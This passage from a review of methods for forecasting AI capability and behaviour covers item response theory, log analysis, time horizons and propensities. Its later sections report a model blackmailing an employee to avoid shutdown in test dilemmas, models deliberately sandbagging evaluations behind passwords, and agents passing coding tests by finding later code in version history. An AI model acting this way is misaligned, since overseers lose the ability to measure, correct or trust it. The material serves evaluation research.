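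| | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| The task | SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| | SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| | GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.794 | 0.932 |
| The whole benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
| | GSO | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

For new pairings, the simple average is the share of other agents that solved the task. For new tasks, it is the agent's success rate, and for new benchmarks, it is the underlying model's success rate.

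The simple average scores above 0.5 here because the comparisons mix agents, some built on models as old as GPT-3.5, and knowing which agent is stronger already helps. That knowledge doesn't help a company with only one agent, so these figures probably overstate how well the method would work for such a company. For the same reason, they are not comparable with ADeLe's figures, which come from forecasting one model at a time.

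New pairings of agents and tasks are the easy case to predict, since other agents' results already show how hard each task is. A deployment is usually much more like a new benchmark, because the customer has its own code and standards, and nobody has results from other agents on the bugs that will come up next month. On a new benchmark, the best forecast is clearly better than the average but closes only a bit more than a third of the gap between the average and the upper bound.

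Some of that distance can't be closed. When Ge and colleagues hid individual results but kept other agents' results on the same tasks, the formula scored 0.870 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.810 on GSO, which are more realistic ceilings. The score of 0.743 on GSO is fairly close to its ceiling, but the 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro is well below, mostly because the difficulty of an unfamiliar task is unknown.

Forecasting is also harder in a real deployment than in the experiment, because the ratings draw on the tests and the reference solution, and a customer who needs the agent won't have the solution. When the ratings use only the problem statement and the repository, the AUROC for new tasks falls from 0.845 to 0.797 on SWE-bench Verified and from 0.774 to 0.713 on GSO, although it hardly changes on Terminal-Bench. A similar loss on a new benchmark would leave the forecasts not much better than the average.

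The results also suggest that, within coding, a detailed description of the task matters more to a forecast than a detailed description of the agent. The formula gives each model a single ability rather than a profile of abilities, yet it still scores 0.939 at ranking hidden results on SWE-bench Verified once the difficulty of each task is known. Like any Rasch model, however, it can never predict that one agent will be better at speeding up programs and another at the command line.

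The method also can't predict how a new model or scaffold will perform, because neither has an ability estimate until someone tests it. Ge and colleagues leave such agents out of their tests, along with agents that combine several models or don't disclose which one they use. Even when the model and scaffold have both been tested but never together, the predicted ability is off by 0.79 on average, enough to turn a true 50% chance of success into a forecast of 31% or 69%. Running the agent on about ten random tasks gives an equally good estimate, and after about 40 the prediction adds almost nothing. A company that can afford a small pilot should probably run one.

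### What the logs show

A forecaster can't tell why an agent passed or failed a test from the result alone, and the result carries over to a new setting only if its cause does. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue for reading the instructions, reasoning, actions, errors and final marking recorded for each run.

Agents often fail because they reach a limit on how long they may work, usually set in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Kirgis and colleagues cite an analysis of cybersecurity tests in which performance rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens used, up to 50 million. If each tenfold increase in tokens added ten percentage points, an agent that solved 20% of the exercises with one million tokens would solve about 37% with 50 million. An inability argument based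 on the smaller token budget would not cover an attacker who can pay for the larger one.

Other failures come from the agent's environment. Tool errors account for half or more of the failed tasks in many agent evaluations, and the research organisation Transluce raised performance on one cybersecurity test by 10% by installing missing Python packages. Failures caused by missing packages won't occur in deployments that have them. Pop-ups and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, hinder web agents in tests and may well hinder them in deployment too. Both problems lower test scores, so predicting an agent's performance requires checking which of them will also be present in deployment.

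Successes can be misleading too. Some agents on SWE-bench solved bugs by finding a later state of the code in the project's version history, which they couldn't do for a customer's unsolved bug. METR found that project maintainers would reject nearly half of the SWE-bench solutions that passed. If that share held elsewhere, maintainers would accept only a little over 30% of the solutions from an agent with a 60% pass rate.

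The researchers' own case study is τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. They scored 13 models by the share of tasks that each would complete five times out of five. After reading the logs, they concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty, for instance because the expected answer broke the airline's own policy. Removing those tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the average on the faulty tasks had been below 2%. Kirgis and colleagues describe this as capability that the benchmark had hidden. But log analysis also needs caution, because deciding which tasks are faulty takes judgement. A team at Amazon agreed with the researchers on 41 of the 50 tasks, while two AI judges flagged 33 and 35 tasks as faulty.

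The logs also showed a difference between Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, which had similar overall scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the customer pushes for something the policy forbids, and GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in. Thirteen tasks are too few for a precise rate, but the difference matters when choosing between the two models because a real airline has many customers who push.

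### Task length as a measure of difficulty

One simple proxy for the difficulty of a new task is how long it would take a person. METR uses this proxy to define an agent's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at around 50 minutes and found that the longest horizon among AI models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

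Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tested whether human time really tracks difficulty for AI. They used a version of item response theory that also gives each task a discrimination, a, which is how sharply success on it separates strong agents from weak ones:

P(success) = σ(a × (ability − difficulty))

Across METR's 170 tasks, difficulty estimated from AI results alone rose linearly with the logarithm of the time humans took, which accounted for 81% of the variation in difficulty. Each additional unit of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time, so a task three units harder than a ten-minute task would take a person nearly two hours.

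Liu and colleagues then estimated human times from AI results on other benchmarks. On Cybench, a set of security exercises, 92.3% of their estimates were between half and twice the recorded time. They had to leave out every exercise that no model solved, because its difficulty can't be estimated. For the remaining exercises, the estimates explained less than half of the variation in recorded times. They also found that the best horizon doubled about every six months. They present this as independent support for METR's trend, but it is only partly independent because they used METR's tasks and human times to set the scale.

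There is little data for estimating time horizons on the longest tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval spans more than three and a half doublings, or almost two years of progress at six months per doubling. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test set contains few very long tasks, and that the times humans take on them are more often guessed than measured.

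A 50% chance of success is also too low for most uses. Liu and colleagues found that the best models of 2025 had horizons of roughly one to two and a half hours at 50% reliability, but mostly under an hour at 80%. Horizons have grown a lot since then, but a user who needs higher reliability should still expect a much shorter horizon than the 50% figure.

### Whether time horizons carry over to messy work

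METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, unlike most real work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* suggests thinking of a two-hour task as what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, rather than someone who already knows the project. A manager who times jobs by how long experienced staff take is therefore measuring something different from METR.

METR (2026) also cautions that benchmarks made of tasks a computer can mark will tend to overestimate performance on real work, because developers can train models on any such task and do so heavily. To avoid this, designers have to make a benchmark more realistic than the developers' own training tasks, which is hard.

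The newest evidence supports this worry. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities kept improving exponentially. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

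Two kinds of task are a narrow basis for a conclusion about all messy work, and producing a useful new evaluation is hard for people too. Still, the results suggest that measuring a task by how long it takes a person leaves out an important factor, whether the answer is easy to check. If two jobs each take a person a week, an agent may be far better at the one with a clear test of success. Ge and colleagues do rate how hard a solution is to verify, but every task in their data has an automatic check, so their results can't show what happens without one.

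### Whether the estimates themselves are reliable

The formula for coding agents and the link to human time both depend on item response theory. Its standard fitting methods were designed for exams, which may have thousands of pupils and a few dozen questions. AI researchers often have thousands of questions but only a few dozen models, many of them closely related.

*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods of estimating models' abilities and questions' difficulties under 18,000 conditions. It used simulated results modelled on six widely used benchmarks, so the true abilities and difficulties were known. The classical methods could become too slow for large benchmarks. The faster methods could give unreliable difficulty estimates and rankings when there were few models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell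 curve.

A dataset of many models can contain few distinct ones. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) uses results from 1,000 open-weight models, but these cover only 50 combinations of model family and size. Ge and colleagues have 74 models and 72 scaffolds, but 46 of the scaffolds appear only once. They say that many of the scaffold abilities can't be estimated accurately, and that a scaffold seen once with a strong model tends to get a high score. Their forecasts are better supported than their individual estimates, because they checked the forecasts against results not used to fit the formula.

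Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They tested 192 models across eight safety benchmarks and found that about ten well-chosen questions were enough to recover a model's score on several of them, at 1–3% of the usual cost. This is good evidence that the method can shorten a test, but not that it can predict behaviour in new contexts.

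Liu and colleagues checked their estimates by deleting 70% of the results at random, and the difficulties stayed in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.94. Random deletion leaves some results from every kind of model, so it doesn't test the problem that Jiang and colleagues describe. A developer using such an estimate in a safety case could instead delete whole model families and refit the estimates to the remaining results. If the estimated difficulty of a dangerous task changes by a unit or two, the safety margin has to be at least that much wider.

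## Predicting a new model from the record of earlier ones

The forecasts for exam questions and coding agents needed past results from the system being forecast. A new model has few or none, so a forecaster has to assume that some pattern across earlier models will hold for the next one. Researchers have found several such patterns, and the clearest failure came when developers changed how models work.

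### Accuracy on familiar and shifted data

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 image classifiers and tested them on images similar to their training data and on images that differed in source, location or quality. Accuracy was usually lower on the second kind, but it could be predicted from accuracy on the first. Across 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, a straight line relating the two accuracies explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected version of the dataset. For satellite images taken years after the training images, the figure was 98.4%.

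The line appears when both accuracies are plotted on a probit scale, which turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. Suppose earlier models lie on a line through zero with a slope of 0.7. A new model with 95% accuracy on familiar images is at 1.64 on this scale. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 1.15, which predicts an accuracy of about 87.5% on the shifted images. The forecaster needs results from older models in both settings to draw the line, but only has to test the new model on the familiar images.

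Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simplified case. Two classes of image form two round clouds of points in a space with many dimensions, and a classifier separates them with a flat boundary. If the shift changes the width of the clouds or the distance between them, it multiplies every classifier's probit score by the same factor. The shift may also push the clouds in a random direction, but this hardly matters because, with so many dimensions, that direction is almost perpendicular to the one any given classifier relies on. The explanation fails if the shift affects features that some models rely on and others don't.

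That may be what happens with tumour detection. When Miller and colleagues tested models on tissue samples from a hospital that had supplied no training data, models that were 95% accurate at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50% (chance) to 95%. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that the relationship can even reverse. If the training data contain labelling noise and many irrelevant features, models that do better on familiar data can do worse on shifted data.

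A hospital can get some warning of this without labelling its own slides. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that where accuracy follows a line, the rate at which pairs of models agree follows a similar line, and measuring agreement doesn't require the right answers. The line can also depend on how the models were trained. On wildlife photographs from new camera locations, models first trained on a broader collection of images followed a different line from models trained from scratch.

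### Predicting hard tasks from easy ones

Language models learn from so much text that it is hard to say which data are familiar to them. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) looked instead for a link between models' performance on easy tests and on harder tasks. They collected 77 models' scores on standard benchmarks and used principal component analysis to find the few combinations of scores that explain most of the differences between models. Three combinations accounted for about 97% of the variation, and the first alone for nearly 80%. The researchers interpret the three as general ability, reasoning and programming.

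A logistic curve then connects a model's three components to its score on a harder task:

score = σ(w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + c)

The forecaster fits the weights w and the constant c to weaker models and applies them to stronger ones. Earlier scaling laws predicted performance from the computing power used in training. This works within one family of models but not across families, because some developers get more ability from the same computing power. Ruan and colleagues assume that families differ only in how efficiently they turn computing power into ability and share the curve above, which lets the forecaster pool dozens of public models instead of relying on the three to five in a typical family.

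The researchers fitted the curve to 47 weaker models and used it to predict how 30 stronger ones would do on tasks where ability had seemed to appear suddenly, such as unscrambling words. These predictions were much more accurate than predictions based on computing power. The researchers published their curves in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1-405B. The curves were still accurate. This is unusually good evidence, because nobody can adjust a published curve to fit models that don't exist yet.

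There is less evidence on agents. Ruan and colleagues say they precisely predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from weaker models, but they held out only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one agent benchmark and only GPT-4 on the other. Programming ability had a large weight in the predictions for both benchmarks, so a single average would tend to underrate a model that is unusually good at code.

### One scale for many benchmarks

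Easy tests stop being useful once every new model gets nearly full marks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, deal with this by joining old and new benchmarks into one scale, using models that took several of them. Their formula resembles item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of questions:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The formula was fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit gives GPT-4 a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts a score of 33% for GPT-4o and 88% for GPT-5.

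A single number per model works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounts for 81% of the variation in scores on average, although the researchers fitted it to the same scores. The errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. A forecaster who knows which company made a model can therefore improve on the single number, and a capability profile should help for the same reason.

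The common scale also lets researchers extrapolate over time. The best models' capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, and at that rate would reach around 4.4 by October 2028. Ho and colleagues tested this method by forecasting as if it were September 2024, and found that it would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. Every model that advanced the frontier after that date was a reasoning model.

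The researchers also looked for changes in the rate of progress and found that it rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in the spring of 2024. A forecast that assumed the slower rate would have been 0.34 units too low after a year, twice the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Such a change is hard to detect as it happens. In simulations where progress never sped up, the researchers' method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time.

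### Estimating ability from problems a model has solved

Joining benchmarks still requires one that is hard for the newest models, and hard questions take time to write. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether easy questions still provide useful information. When two models solve the same problem, their transcripts (the records of their reasoning, tool use and answers) may show that one solved it more skilfully.

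The researchers tested this on past models. They grouped the models by half-year of release and used each group as a reference for predicting the next. For each half-year, they counted a question as solved if the three strongest reference models all answered it correctly, and as unsolved otherwise. The forecaster received only correct transcripts from the solved questions and predicted each new model's ability on the unsolved ones. The researchers measured that ability with item response theory.

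The most successful method compares transcripts in pairs:

1. A judge, which is one of the stronger reference models, reads two correct transcripts for the same question and picks the one from the more capable model. It sees each pair in both orders.
2. The researchers turn the verdicts for each pair of models into log odds, L = ln[(wins + 1) / (losses + 1)].
3. They know the reference models' abilities, so they can estimate how much L rises for each unit of difference in ability. Call this sensitivity k.
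4. The judge compares the new model with each reference model. Each comparison gives an estimate: the reference model's ability plus L/k.
5. They average these estimates, giving more weight to benchmarks where the verdicts were more consistent, and pull the result slightly towards the reference models' average.

For example, if a new model wins 74 of 100 comparisons, L is ln(75/27), or about 1.02. With k = 1, the new model is about one unit more capable than the reference.

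On one physics question from the study, a weaker model recalled the answer as a "classic" result, while a stronger one derived it. The judge preferred the derivation whichever answer came first, but missed a mistake in it, so the judge seems to have rewarded the presence of a proof rather than its quality.

The table gives the average squared error for 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026. The baseline assigns every new model the average ability of the reference models.

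| Field | Baseline | Comparing transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| All four | 1.37 | 0.26 |

The overall reduction corresponds to a typical error of about 0.5 units instead of 1.2. Other uses of the transcripts did much worse. Having the judge score one transcript at a time gave an error of 1.01, and a formula based on features such as length and hedging words gave 0.86.

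The baseline is easy to beat, however, because it leaves out any improvement in models from one half-year to the next. The paper's overall ability estimates for coding average −0.91 for the models of early 2025, 0.31 for late 2025 and 1.33 for early 2026. Someone who expected the first gain to repeat would have predicted 1.52 for every model in the last group, with a squared error of about 0.14. Comparing transcripts had an error of 0.11 for that group, measured against slightly different ability estimates. Much of its advantage in coding may therefore come from detecting that the new models are better overall, which someone could also have predicted from a simple trend.

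The method also benefits from its definition of a solved question, which includes some questions that weaker models still fail, so the benchmark isn't fully saturated. When the researchers kept only questions that every model answered correctly, the error rose from 19% of the baseline's error to 49%. It was 19% in coding but 118% in science, worse than the baseline. Science transcripts are often short, which leaves less for a judge to compare.

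### Closed models

Developers of the most capable models usually hide the models' reasoning, which removes useful evidence. When the researchers hid the reasoning in open models' transcripts, the method's error roughly tripled or quadrupled in coding, cybersecurity and science. The method then beat the baseline on all six closed models they tried, each with its reasoning hidden: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

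This is encouraging for outside evaluators, who often see what a closed model did but not how it reasoned. But the test covered only coding, where the method works best, and the improvement varied between models.

### Why reasoning models broke the calibration

The method failed badly when the researchers used models from late 2024 to predict the mathematical ability of eight models from early 2025. The average squared error was 0.24 for the three non-reasoning models and 6.20 for the five reasoning models. The judges underestimated the measured ability of the reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The error over all eight models was 3.97, worse than the 3.41 for the baseline, which assumed no progress.

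The calibration in step 3 assumes that a given difference in ability always affects the judge's verdicts by the same amount. Suppose each extra unit of ability raised L by 1 among the older models, but raises it by only 0.3 among reasoning models, because much of their extra ability shows up only on hard problems. If a reasoning model wins 74 of 100 comparisons, the old calibration puts it one unit above the reference, when the true gap is 3.4 units. These sensitivities are invented, but they give an error of the size the researchers found.

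The judges may also have misread the reasoning. A model that tries an approach, doubts it and starts again could look less capable than one that writes a clean solution, even if the same habit helps it solve harder problems. Misreading can't be the whole explanation, because hiding the reasoning reduced the error only to 3.37, and with five models even that reduction could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that the arrival of reasoning models changed the relationship between a model's transcripts and its ability.

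The researchers estimate the method's uncertainty by leaving out one reference model at a time and predicting it from the others. All the reference models came from the same half-year, so this check shows how well the method predicts similar models, but not what will happen when developers find a new way to make models capable. More data of the same kind would not have helped with that.

A large jump in ability is not enough to cause the failure. In the later periods, the error grew with the time between the reference models and the new models, but not with how far the new models exceeded the strongest reference model. In science, predictions for early 2026 had an error of 0.25 with reference models from the previous half-year, 0.47 with models from the half-year before that, and 10.39 with models from 2023. Recalibrating often is therefore sensible, but the reasoning-model failure happened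 with reference models only half a year old.

A developer could at least check whether a new model's transcripts look different from those of earlier models. Transcripts did change in early 2025, and the formula based on features such as length had a mean squared error of 578 in mathematics. That is too inaccurate for forecasting, but a sudden change in the features is a good reason to test the new model on hard problems before trusting any estimate from easy ones. The check works less well on closed models because their reasoning, the part most likely to have changed, may be hidden.

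### How wider forecasts have turned out

The judges erred in the more dangerous direction, by underestimating the new models, and human forecasters have recently done the same. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
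| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI can complete with 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| When AI would solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about both benchmarks than most forecasters. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

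Two of Todd's explanations also apply to the statistical methods. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster one continued. Todd also treated benchmark points as equal steps. On a logistic curve, going from 2% to 4% takes nearly as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score that has just doubled may be about to rise quickly.

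Most of these misses could have the same cause, which makes them weaker evidence of a general bias than the same number of independent misses would be. If reasoning models and the methods that followed sped up progress in mathematics and programming together, forecasters made one large mistake that affected their answers to many questions. Todd and most others also correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. A forecaster who responds to the misses by raising every estimate could easily overshoot if progress slows.

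Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compares Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with the trend in AI hacking ability. Anthropic had restricted access to the model in April because of its skill at hacking, and sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on several tests. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, using a method similar to the one behind its common capability scale. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. The sceptics had relied partly on results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly on benchmarks where both models scored close to the maximum.

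The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports a step up over earlier models, with significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Whether this was a surprise depends on what the forecaster extrapolates. The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos fits the trend once one allows for its larger size, and that the real break was that developers could once again make models larger. A forecaster who knew the next model's size could have done better than one who knew only its release date, but outsiders rarely know the size.

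The benchmarks in Epoch AI's index mostly measure how well a model can exploit a known software flaw. An attacker also has to find the flaw, and no unsaturated benchmark measured that. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations in May was 262% above its 2025 level, but Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for them, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. The maintainers of curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, received reports from Mythos Preview of one minor flaw and four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the advance in exploiting flaws was large, but that it is unclear how much finding them improved.

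The size of the jump matters for safety cases that cover future models. Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro also covered immediate successors within four months. A time limit protects against ordinary progress, but a successor as far ahead of trend as Mythos Preview would make roughly eleven months of expected progress in four. A limit on measured capability, like the buffer in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, would be safer because it applies however quickly a model exceeds it.

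## What a capability profile leaves out: tendencies, withheld effort and recognised tests

A limit on measured capability protects people only if the measurement finds what the model can do, and even a complete measurement doesn't establish how the model will behave. For example, a system may be able to find the most productive way to assign staff to tasks but assign them badly because it favours one gender. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) use a similar example in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* to argue that forecasts must also account for propensities, a model's systematic behavioural tendencies.

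### Tendencies that can be too strong or too weak

More ability never makes success less likely, so the usual curve in item response theory only rises. A propensity can fail in both directions. An investor who ignores risk will lose money, and one who is terrified of it will never invest. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each task a band of acceptable levels, from l to u:

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

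Here θ is the model's level on the propensity and a sets how steep the edges are. The constant A makes the probability 1 in the middle of the band, and the probability falls to roughly 0.5 at either edge. If no amount of the propensity is too much, the last factor becomes 1 and the formula reduces to the ordinary curve for abilities.

The width of the band depends on the task. Suppose a model with a preference for red has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot holds $101, even a slight preference leads to failure, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does.

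The scales run from −3 to +3, and GPT-4.1 rated each question's band using a rubric. In one question, a researcher can choose a guaranteed $500, a guaranteed $400 or a 75.2% chance of $515. The gamble is worth about $387 on average, so the right choice is the guaranteed $500. GPT-4.1 gave this question a band from −1, a mild taste for risk, to +3, an absolute preference for certainty.

The team made about 350 easy questions for each of four propensities: risk aversion, extraversion, a preference for red over blue, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on things one knows nothing about. A model's level is the value of θ that best fits its answers. For risk aversion, Llama 3.2, a small Meta model, scored −2.79, and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored +0.85. With a basic slope of 1, the formula gives Llama a 5% chance of taking the $500 and the DeepSeek model almost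 100%. But Llama 3.2 is so small that some of its choices may reflect bad arithmetic rather than a taste for risk. The formula can also fit poorly, and for GPT-4o's attitude to risk the fit was slightly worse than assuming the same chance of success on every question.

To check the scales, the researchers instructed twelve models to have a mild, strong or absolute preference in one direction or the other. The measured level followed the instruction closely, with a correlation of at least 0.9 for most pairs of model and propensity. This is good evidence that the scales measure something real. It also means a customer can change a propensity with a sentence or two of instructions, so measuring the model without those instructions may not describe the deployed system.

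### Whether propensities improve the forecasts

The researchers then trained assessors on the 18 ADeLe demand levels, with and without ratings of how much each question depends on the propensities. They first used 360 questions that each come with a short text. For half of the questions, the text doesn't contain the answer, so a model too eager to answer will fail them. Adding the rating for ultracrepidarianism raised the average AUROC from 0.676 to 0.694. Adding the ratings for the other three propensities as well gave 0.690.

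That collection suits the method, because the researchers chose it as one where ultracrepidarianism should matter. A harder test used six existing benchmarks, including law school and civil service exams, and twelve models:

| Questions to forecast | Average change in AUROC | Models with better forecasts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | +0.0015 | 8 of 12 | 0.38 |
| Held-out benchmarks | +0.0190 | 10 of 12 | 0.0068 |

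Adding the propensities made no detectable difference on familiar questions, but on new benchmarks it led to about one more correctly ranked pair in 50. The p-value probably overstates the certainty of this improvement because it was calculated as if the twelve models were independent, although they answered the same questions and several belong to the same family. The assessors also used ratings of the questions rather than measurements of the models' propensities, so the result is only indirect evidence that a model's risk aversion measured in one setting could predict its choices in another.

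Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more for agents, long tasks and social situations, but they haven't tested this. It seems likely, because a model has many more chances to be reckless when managing a company's bank account than when taking an exam.

Leaving propensities out makes forecasts of success too high wherever the model's tendencies fall outside the range a task requires. It usually makes forecasts of harm too high as well, because a model that could help with an attack may refuse nearly every time. A developer who wants a safety assessment to count those refusals has to show that the model will keep refusing in situations nobody tested.

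### Good behaviour that stays close to the test

Training can make a model behave well on a test without making it behave much better elsewhere. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this at Anthropic with a set of fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent that reads a company's email learns that an employee is about to shut it down, and also that he is having an affair. The test counts how often the model resorts to blackmail, and two similar scenarios cover sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Averaged over the three, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. The researchers then trained it further on different data:

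| Further training | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the right action | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the right action and good reasons for it | About 3% |
| The same, with almost three times as much data | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma of their own | About 1%, with 1/28 as much data |

The advice in the last row differs from the test because the user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it. The model trained on this advice also did best on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which covers a much broader range of misbehaviour. Training the model to act well in dilemmas like those in the test improved the test result but not the results of separate audits.

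The same score of 1% can therefore support different forecasts. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to near zero after it was trained on dilemmas similar to those in the test. But in situations very different from those dilemmas, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The test scores alone would have suggested that the two models were about equally safe.

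Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 misbehaved because its safety training consisted mostly of chat without tools, so in situations the training didn't cover, the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about AI. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

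Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Spec Midtraining* that the same alignment fine-tuning can generalise to different values in two models, depending on which description of its intended behaviour each model was trained on beforehand. A tester who tried only situations like those in the fine-tuning might not be able to tell the two models apart.

This kind of error makes forecasts of harm too low. The best partial correction is to keep some tests out of training, make them as different from the training data as possible, and give them the most weight. Outside evaluators should also ask what the developer trained on, because they can't tell from the score. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with Anthropic's smaller models and in-house tests, and they say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations those tests don't cover.

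### Abilities that testing fails to draw out

A model may also be able to do more than its profile shows. Missing software and tight token limits can hide some abilities during testing, though testers can fix both with money and care. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, so even a careful measurement goes out of date.

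Sandbagging, in which a model conceals its true ability during a test, is harder to fix. DeepMind's reviewers had complained that the company's safety case did not rule it out. Developers might cause sandbagging by accident, for example if training meant to remove a dangerous skill only hides the skill.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested how well evaluators can catch models that deliberately underperform. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, split into two teams. The red team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the red team prove the ability was still there. The other three were honest but had distracting habits or other features that might arouse suspicion. The blue team had to say which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

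In the first round, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models, and the only model it was confident enough to deploy was a sandbagger. In the second round, it had another 80 hours and could train the models. It classified two of the five correctly.

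Training was much better at recovering the hidden ability than at identifying which models were sandbagging. A single correct demonstration of a test task restored both sandbagging models' full performance on that task, but demonstrations of other tasks did not. Some models that weren't sandbagging also improved after training, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging.

This ambiguity matters less to a forecaster than it did to the blue team. If one example raises a model's score from 30% to 60%, then 60% is the better estimate of what a determined user could get out of it, whether the model was hiding the ability or needed an example. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train a model on the test task before measuring a dangerous capability. They warn that their password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms because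 of its own goals. The tasks also had clear right answers, which are easier to demonstrate than skills such as good judgement during a long attack.

Other researchers have tried to detect sandbagging from the answers alone. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a test that neuropsychologists use on patients who may be faking memory loss. Someone who guesses on 100 four-option questions should get about 25 right, and fewer than one guesser in 1,000 would get 10 or fewer. A patient who scores 10 probably knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. The method didn't work on small language models told to underperform. According to the follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), none of the 12 conditions in the pilot produced scores significantly below chance. Llama-3-8B complied by favouring certain positions in the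 list, choosing option E or F 58% of the time. That pattern is a warning sign, but a more capable model could presumably avoid it.

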